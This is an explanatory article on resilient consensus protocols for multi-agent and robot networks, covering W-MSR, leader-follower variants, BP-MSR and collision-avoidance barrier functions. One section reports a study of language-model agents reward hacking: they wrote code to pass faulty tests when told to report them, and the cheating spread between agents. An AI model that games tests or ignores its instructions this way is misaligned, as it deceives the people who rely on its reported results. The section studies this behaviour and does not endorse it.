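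The box includes the velocities between −α and α because an agent can end up moving at one of them, even though the sign rule prescribes only −α, 0 or α. Suppose g(x) = x and an agent has kept two values, one rising at α and the other constant. When the agent is exactly midway between them, the total is zero and the protocol sets its velocity to zero, but the midpoint continues to rise at α/2. The agent falls behind, rises at α and catches up again, in ever shorter cycles. In the limit it rises at α/2.

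The box permits motions unrelated to the protocol, including one in which every agent stands still forever. The theorem therefore guarantees that some permitted motion exists, but not one in which the agents follow the sign rule at almost every moment. This is a weakness in the argument, because the rest of the proof assumes that they follow it.

The attacker's signals need only be Lebesgue measurable, which roughly means that they can be averaged over time. The rational/irrational signal meets this condition because the rational moments add up to zero time. Mathematicians cannot prove that unmeasurable signals exist without the axiom of choice, so the condition excludes nothing that an engineer would meet.

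### Why the gap closes

Let M be the highest value among the normal agents, m the lowest, and V = M − m the gap between them. As under W-MSR, a normal agent at M discards every value above its own. Its total is therefore zero or negative, so M never rises. By the same argument, m never falls, so every normal agent stays within the starting range.

While the gap is not zero, the counting argument for W-MSR applies to the set of agents exactly at M and the set exactly at m. On a (2F + 1)-robust network, one of these sets, say the one at M, contains an agent that keeps at least one value lower than its own. It keeps no higher value, so its total is negative and it moves down at the full speed α.

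One such agent would not be enough if others stayed at the top. But if some agents leave the top while others remain, the graph of M against time has a corner at that moment, and M has no definite rate of change there. Usevitch and Panagou show that M has a definite rate at almost all times. At those times all the agents at the top must be moving together, so M falls at α. Since m does not fall, the gap shrinks at a rate of at least α:

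V(t) ≤ V(0) − αt

The gap must therefore reach zero by time V(0)/α. After that, the highest value cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, so the agreed value never changes. The proof establishes V(0)/α only as an upper limit, although the paper gives it as the time of agreement. If the highest value falls while the lowest rises, the gap closes at rate 2α and the agents agree in half that time.

The limit does not depend on the number of agents, the function g or the layout of the network, as long as the network is robust enough. The agents do not know V(0), but a designer who knows the range of possible starting values can calculate the limit in advance.

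### Simulation and practical limits

Usevitch and Panagou tested the protocol on 15 agents, each of which sends its value to the next 11 around a circle. Their earlier result on circulant digraphs shows that this network is at least 6-robust, which is enough for F = 2. They gave the agents random starting values between 0 and 50, set α to 10, and chose g(x) = x³/10 + x⁵/1,000 + x⁷/10,000. Two randomly chosen agents were malicious. The normal agents reached agreement, which the theory guarantees within 50/10 = 5 time units. The simulation did not include Byzantine agents.

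The model is much simpler than most robots. Each agent's state is a single number, and the agent can change its velocity instantly, which no vehicle with mass can do. Agents also receive their in-neighbours' signals continuously and without delay.

Another problem is chattering, the rapid switching of a controller that has only full speed up, full speed down and stop. If a computer updates the velocity every 0.01 time units and α = 10, the agent moves in steps of 0.1. It will usually overshoot the common value, turn round and overshoot again. The agents then agree only to within roughly one step, so the protocol loses much of its advantage over asymptotic methods, though it still gives a time limit. Usevitch notes in his dissertation that a larger α speeds up agreement but worsens chattering, and that the force a machine can apply also limits α. He leaves standard methods for suppressing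 chattering to future work.

### Later protocols

Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions, but often lose the time limit by doing so. Fu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks*, use a model with inertia and several interacting coordinates, which can describe spacecraft, robot arms and ships. In each coordinate, an agent sorts its in-neighbours' values and steers towards the midpoint between the (F + 1)th smallest and the (F + 1)th largest. With F = 1 and values of 18, 20, 22 and 40, it would steer towards 21. The values it sorts are auxiliary variables constructed so that the coordinates can be handled separately. Some other methods for several coordinates need the network to be more robust with each added coordinate.

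Agents in this scheme send messages only when certain events occur, with a guaranteed minimum time between messages, and estimate one another's states in the meantime. Byzantine agents may send signals that jump, or stop sending. But the agreement is asymptotic, and Fu and colleagues require positions and velocities only to remain bounded, not to stay within the range of the starting values.

*Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) also handles several coordinates, without needing F in advance. It too works towards agreement asymptotically, in discrete time steps.

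Agents can also reach exact agreement if their values are whole numbers, because the gap between their values cannot keep shrinking without reaching zero. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for reaching such agreement despite malicious or Byzantine agents, even when messages arrive late and agents update at different times.

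Fixed-time methods give a stronger guarantee because their time limit holds for all starting values, whereas the limit V(0)/α grows with the initial gap. Lv, Gong and Duan (2025) use fixed-time control to make agents track a leader under malicious attack. Each agent estimates the leader's state and some of the unknown disturbances that the attack causes, then compensates for those disturbances, but FTRC-P does not need these estimates.

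## Safety as resilience to adversarial members

Usevitch defines resilience relative to a system model, an objective, and an adversary model that specifies the limits on what misbehaving agents can do. A system is resilient if it is guaranteed to achieve its objective whatever those agents do within those limits.

This definition doesn't require the normal agents to identify the misbehaving ones or know their goals. A broken sensor and a hijacked one that send the same values have the same effect, so one guarantee covers both. The guarantee must hold for the worst attack in the model, so nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is. Usevitch contrasts this with robust control, an older branch of control theory that mostly deals with disturbances of limited size, such as gusts of wind, which occur regardless of what the system is trying to do. An attacker looks for weak points and may send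 values of any size.

To conclude from a guarantee of resilient consensus that a real group of robots is safe, an engineer has to assume that:

- every value within the starting range is acceptable;
- the number of misbehaving agents stays within the bound F;
- the network stays robust enough;
- agreement is enough to prevent harm.

### Is the starting range good enough?

W-MSR leaves attackers some influence over where in the starting range the group settles, which is harmless if every value in that range is safe. But if some robots plan to pass a pillar two metres to its left and others two metres to its right, a compromise between these safe plans could take the whole group into the pillar.

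The range may also exclude the value the group needs. If aircraft start at altitudes between 100 and 200 metres and their operator wants them at 300, W-MSR alone cannot take them there. In *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, Usevitch and Panagou (2018) therefore studied networks in which some agents, called leaders, hold a target value and the others, called followers, run W-MSR. The followers do not know which of their in-neighbours are leaders, and attackers may take over leaders as well as followers.

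At least F + 1 leaders are necessary. With only F leaders, followers that all start at the same value never change it, even if no agent misbehaves, because each follower receives at most F values that differ from its own and discards them.

In a (2F + 1)-robust network, choosing any F + 1 agents as leaders does not guarantee that the followers learn the target. Robustness requires only one of the two sets, leaders or followers, to be (2F + 1)-reachable. That set may be the leaders, which ignore what they receive, and the followers may then have too few links from them.

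Usevitch and Panagou instead use a property that Zhang and Sundaram introduced in 2012. A network is **strongly r-robust** with respect to its leaders if every nonempty set of agents that contains no leaders is r-reachable. Every normal follower converges to the target if the network is strongly (2F + 1)-robust, the misbehaving agents satisfy the F-local bound, and the target eventually stops changing.

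The argument starts with the set of all followers. At least one of them must have 2F + 1 in-neighbours outside the set, and these are all leaders, so the network needs at least 2F + 1 leaders. At most F of these leaders misbehave, so, as in the counting argument for W-MSR, the follower keeps at least one normal leader's value and moves towards the target. Among the followers that have not yet moved, one must have 2F + 1 in-neighbours among the leaders and the followers that have moved, so it moves too, and the argument continues through the network. If the operators can secure the leaders so that none ever misbehaves, F + 1 leaders are enough, given suitable links.

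The circular networks described earlier, in which each agent sends to the next k agents, have this property if some run of k consecutive agents includes at least 2F + 1 leaders. In one simulation, Usevitch and Panagou used 30 agents with k = 15, F = 3 and seven consecutive leaders. Three of the leaders misbehaved, but the followers started with values between −25 and 25 and still converged to a target outside that range.

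### When more than F agents misbehave

The same theorem shows how an attack can succeed. Usevitch and Panagou call strong robustness "a two-edged sword" because a large enough group of attackers can take the place of the leaders. Usevitch proves that if a network is strongly (2F + 1)-robust with respect to a group of colluding attackers, and they all keep sending the same value, every normal agent converges to that value, whatever the attackers choose it to be.

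A few attackers may be enough to do this. In the earlier circle of 1,000 agents, where each agent sends to the next five and F = 1, three attackers in a row could bring the other 997 to any value. Even two could push an agent outside the starting range, because an agent that receives extreme values from both discards only one.

A bound F on the number of misbehaving agents is easiest to justify when agents fail independently. But robots of the same model usually run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to take over all of them. The robustness conditions limit F to less than a quarter of the group, or less than half for malicious agents under the F-total bound, so no choice of F can protect a group from a flaw that most of its members share. Running different software on different robots would make such a flaw less likely.

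Misbehaviour can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, which here means cheating on a programming task to pass an automated test, among language-model agents. Each problem had a faulty test that every correct program failed, and the instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete instead of writing code to fit the tests. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted".

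Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the remaining 191 agents in each network cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% (about 57 agents) did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An engineer who set F = 1 because there was one cheater at the start would have been wrong a round later.

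Cheating did not always spread. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, and on a second problem in the same experiment nobody cheated. All the networks ran on a single OpenAI model. In a separate experiment with teams, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

The results of Vaid's 17 experiments challenge an assumption behind W-MSR, that a normal agent stays normal whatever it receives. When an agent running W-MSR discards a number, that number has no further effect. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. For agents like these, a filter might have to remove a bad example before they read it. Vaid leaves testing this to future work. None of the experiments tested a resilient consensus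 protocol, and the agents exchanged code instead of numbers, so the results do not show how well W-MSR would work.

### When the network is not robust enough

Robust networks need many links, and robots lose links as they move apart or run low on power. To handle this, a variant of W-MSR with a sliding window has each agent use the latest value it has received from each in-neighbour over the last T time steps. Usevitch proves that followers still converge to a constant target if the links from each window, taken together, form a strongly (2F + 1)-robust network, so a link doesn't have to work at every time step.

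If even the combined links are too few, some followers may still be well enough connected to follow the leaders. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs*, designed an algorithm that lets each follower decide for itself whether to take part. They call it BP-MSR, after bootstrap percolation, a process in which activity spreads through a network from a few starting points. At each time step:

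1. The leaders are active and the followers are inactive.
2. Every agent tells its out-neighbours whether it is active. A follower becomes active if at least 2F + 1 of its in-neighbours report that they are. The agents repeat this step as many times as there are followers.
3. Active followers send their values and update them with W-MSR. Inactive followers keep their old values and send nothing.

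If every agent reports truthfully, all followers become active exactly when the network is strongly (2F + 1)-robust with respect to the leaders. A computer can therefore check this property quickly, whereas checking ordinary r-robustness is hard.

Lee and Panagou prove that once the target stops changing, every normal follower that keeps becoming active, however irregularly, converges to it. This holds for any sequence of networks. The other normal followers may never converge to the target, but their values stay within the range of values that the normal agents, including the leaders, had when the target became constant.

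An attacker can lie about whether it is active, but this does little damage to the values. An active follower has received at least 2F + 1 reports of activity, at most F of them from misbehaving agents, so at least F + 1 of its active in-neighbours are normal. The attacker can prevent some followers from taking part by claiming to be inactive, but claiming to be active can only increase the number that converge.

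In their simulations, Lee and Panagou used three leaders, six followers and one Byzantine agent, with F = 1. The links alternated between two layouts, neither of which was strongly 3-robust. The leaders' target changed every 50 steps, while the Byzantine agent sent values that swung between −1,000 and 1,000. Under W-MSR and its sliding-window variant, the followers failed to track the target. Under BP-MSR, three of the six tracked it and the other three stayed within the normal agents' range. When they added a third layout to the cycle, three followers converged if the Byzantine agent always claimed to be inactive, and five did if it always claimed to be active.

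Whether partial success is safe depends on the task. A ground robot that keeps its old target may wait harmlessly, but an aircraft that stays at its old altitude while the others descend could be in their way. An inactive follower can detect that it is inactive, so a designer could have it land or move aside. The algorithm also needs a lot of communication, since a group with 100 followers exchanges 100 rounds of activity reports before each update.

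### Agreement does not prevent collisions

Robots that agree on a meeting point can still crash into each other on the way, and a hostile robot can ram another without sending it any false values. Usevitch addresses physical safety with control barrier functions, which are constraints that keep a system inside a set of safe states.

The method starts with a function h of the robots' states that is zero or negative when they are safe and positive when they are not. If two robots must stay at least a distance R apart and their actual distance is d, one choice is h = R² − d². The constraint limits how fast h may rise:

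dh/dt ≤ −κ(h)

Here κ is an increasing function that equals zero when h = 0. With κ(h) = h, for example, h may rise at a rate of up to 4 when it is −4, up to 1 when it is −1, and not at all when it is 0. The robots can therefore approach the limit but never cross it. At each step, a robot solves a small optimisation problem to find the control input closest to the one its task requires, subject to this constraint and its motor limits.

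Earlier methods for groups of robots assumed that all of them would cooperate. The rate dh/dt is a sum with one term for each robot, plus any disturbances. Usevitch sets each hostile robot's term to the largest value its motors allow, and requires the normal robots to choose inputs that still satisfy the constraint. He also adds a safety margin, because real controllers take measurements and change their inputs only at intervals, while the robots keep moving.

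In Usevitch's first simulation, three normal wheeled robots followed a moving formation around obstacles while two hostile robots with half their top speed chased them. The normal robots stayed safe throughout, but they briefly broke the safety limit when he repeated the run without the safety margin. In the second simulation, four normal and four hostile robots moved in three dimensions among ten obstacles. All eight robots had the same limits on speed and acceleration, and the normal ones again stayed safe.

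These two runs do not show that the robots are safe from every starting position. The guarantee holds only while some available input satisfies the constraint, and Usevitch gives two cases in which safety is impossible to guarantee, when hostile robots surround a normal robot and when they pin it against an obstacle. Finding all the starting states from which a safe input will always exist is intractable in general. The method also involves no planning ahead, so a robot may enter a trap it could have avoided. Usevitch suggests combining the method with predictions of how the robots will move.

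Unlike W-MSR, this approach also requires the normal robots to know which robots are hostile. A robot could treat all the others as hostile, but it would then have to compensate for the worst each could do, and would more often have no adequate input. Usevitch proposes identifying hostile robots by their movements, since a robot that does too little to keep h down may be trying to cause a collision.

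In their workshop overview, Usevitch and Panagou suggest that machine learning might help agents recognise false information, which could reduce the number of links a resilient network needs. They expect the need for resilience to grow as distributed systems spread, but the overview does not cover language models.
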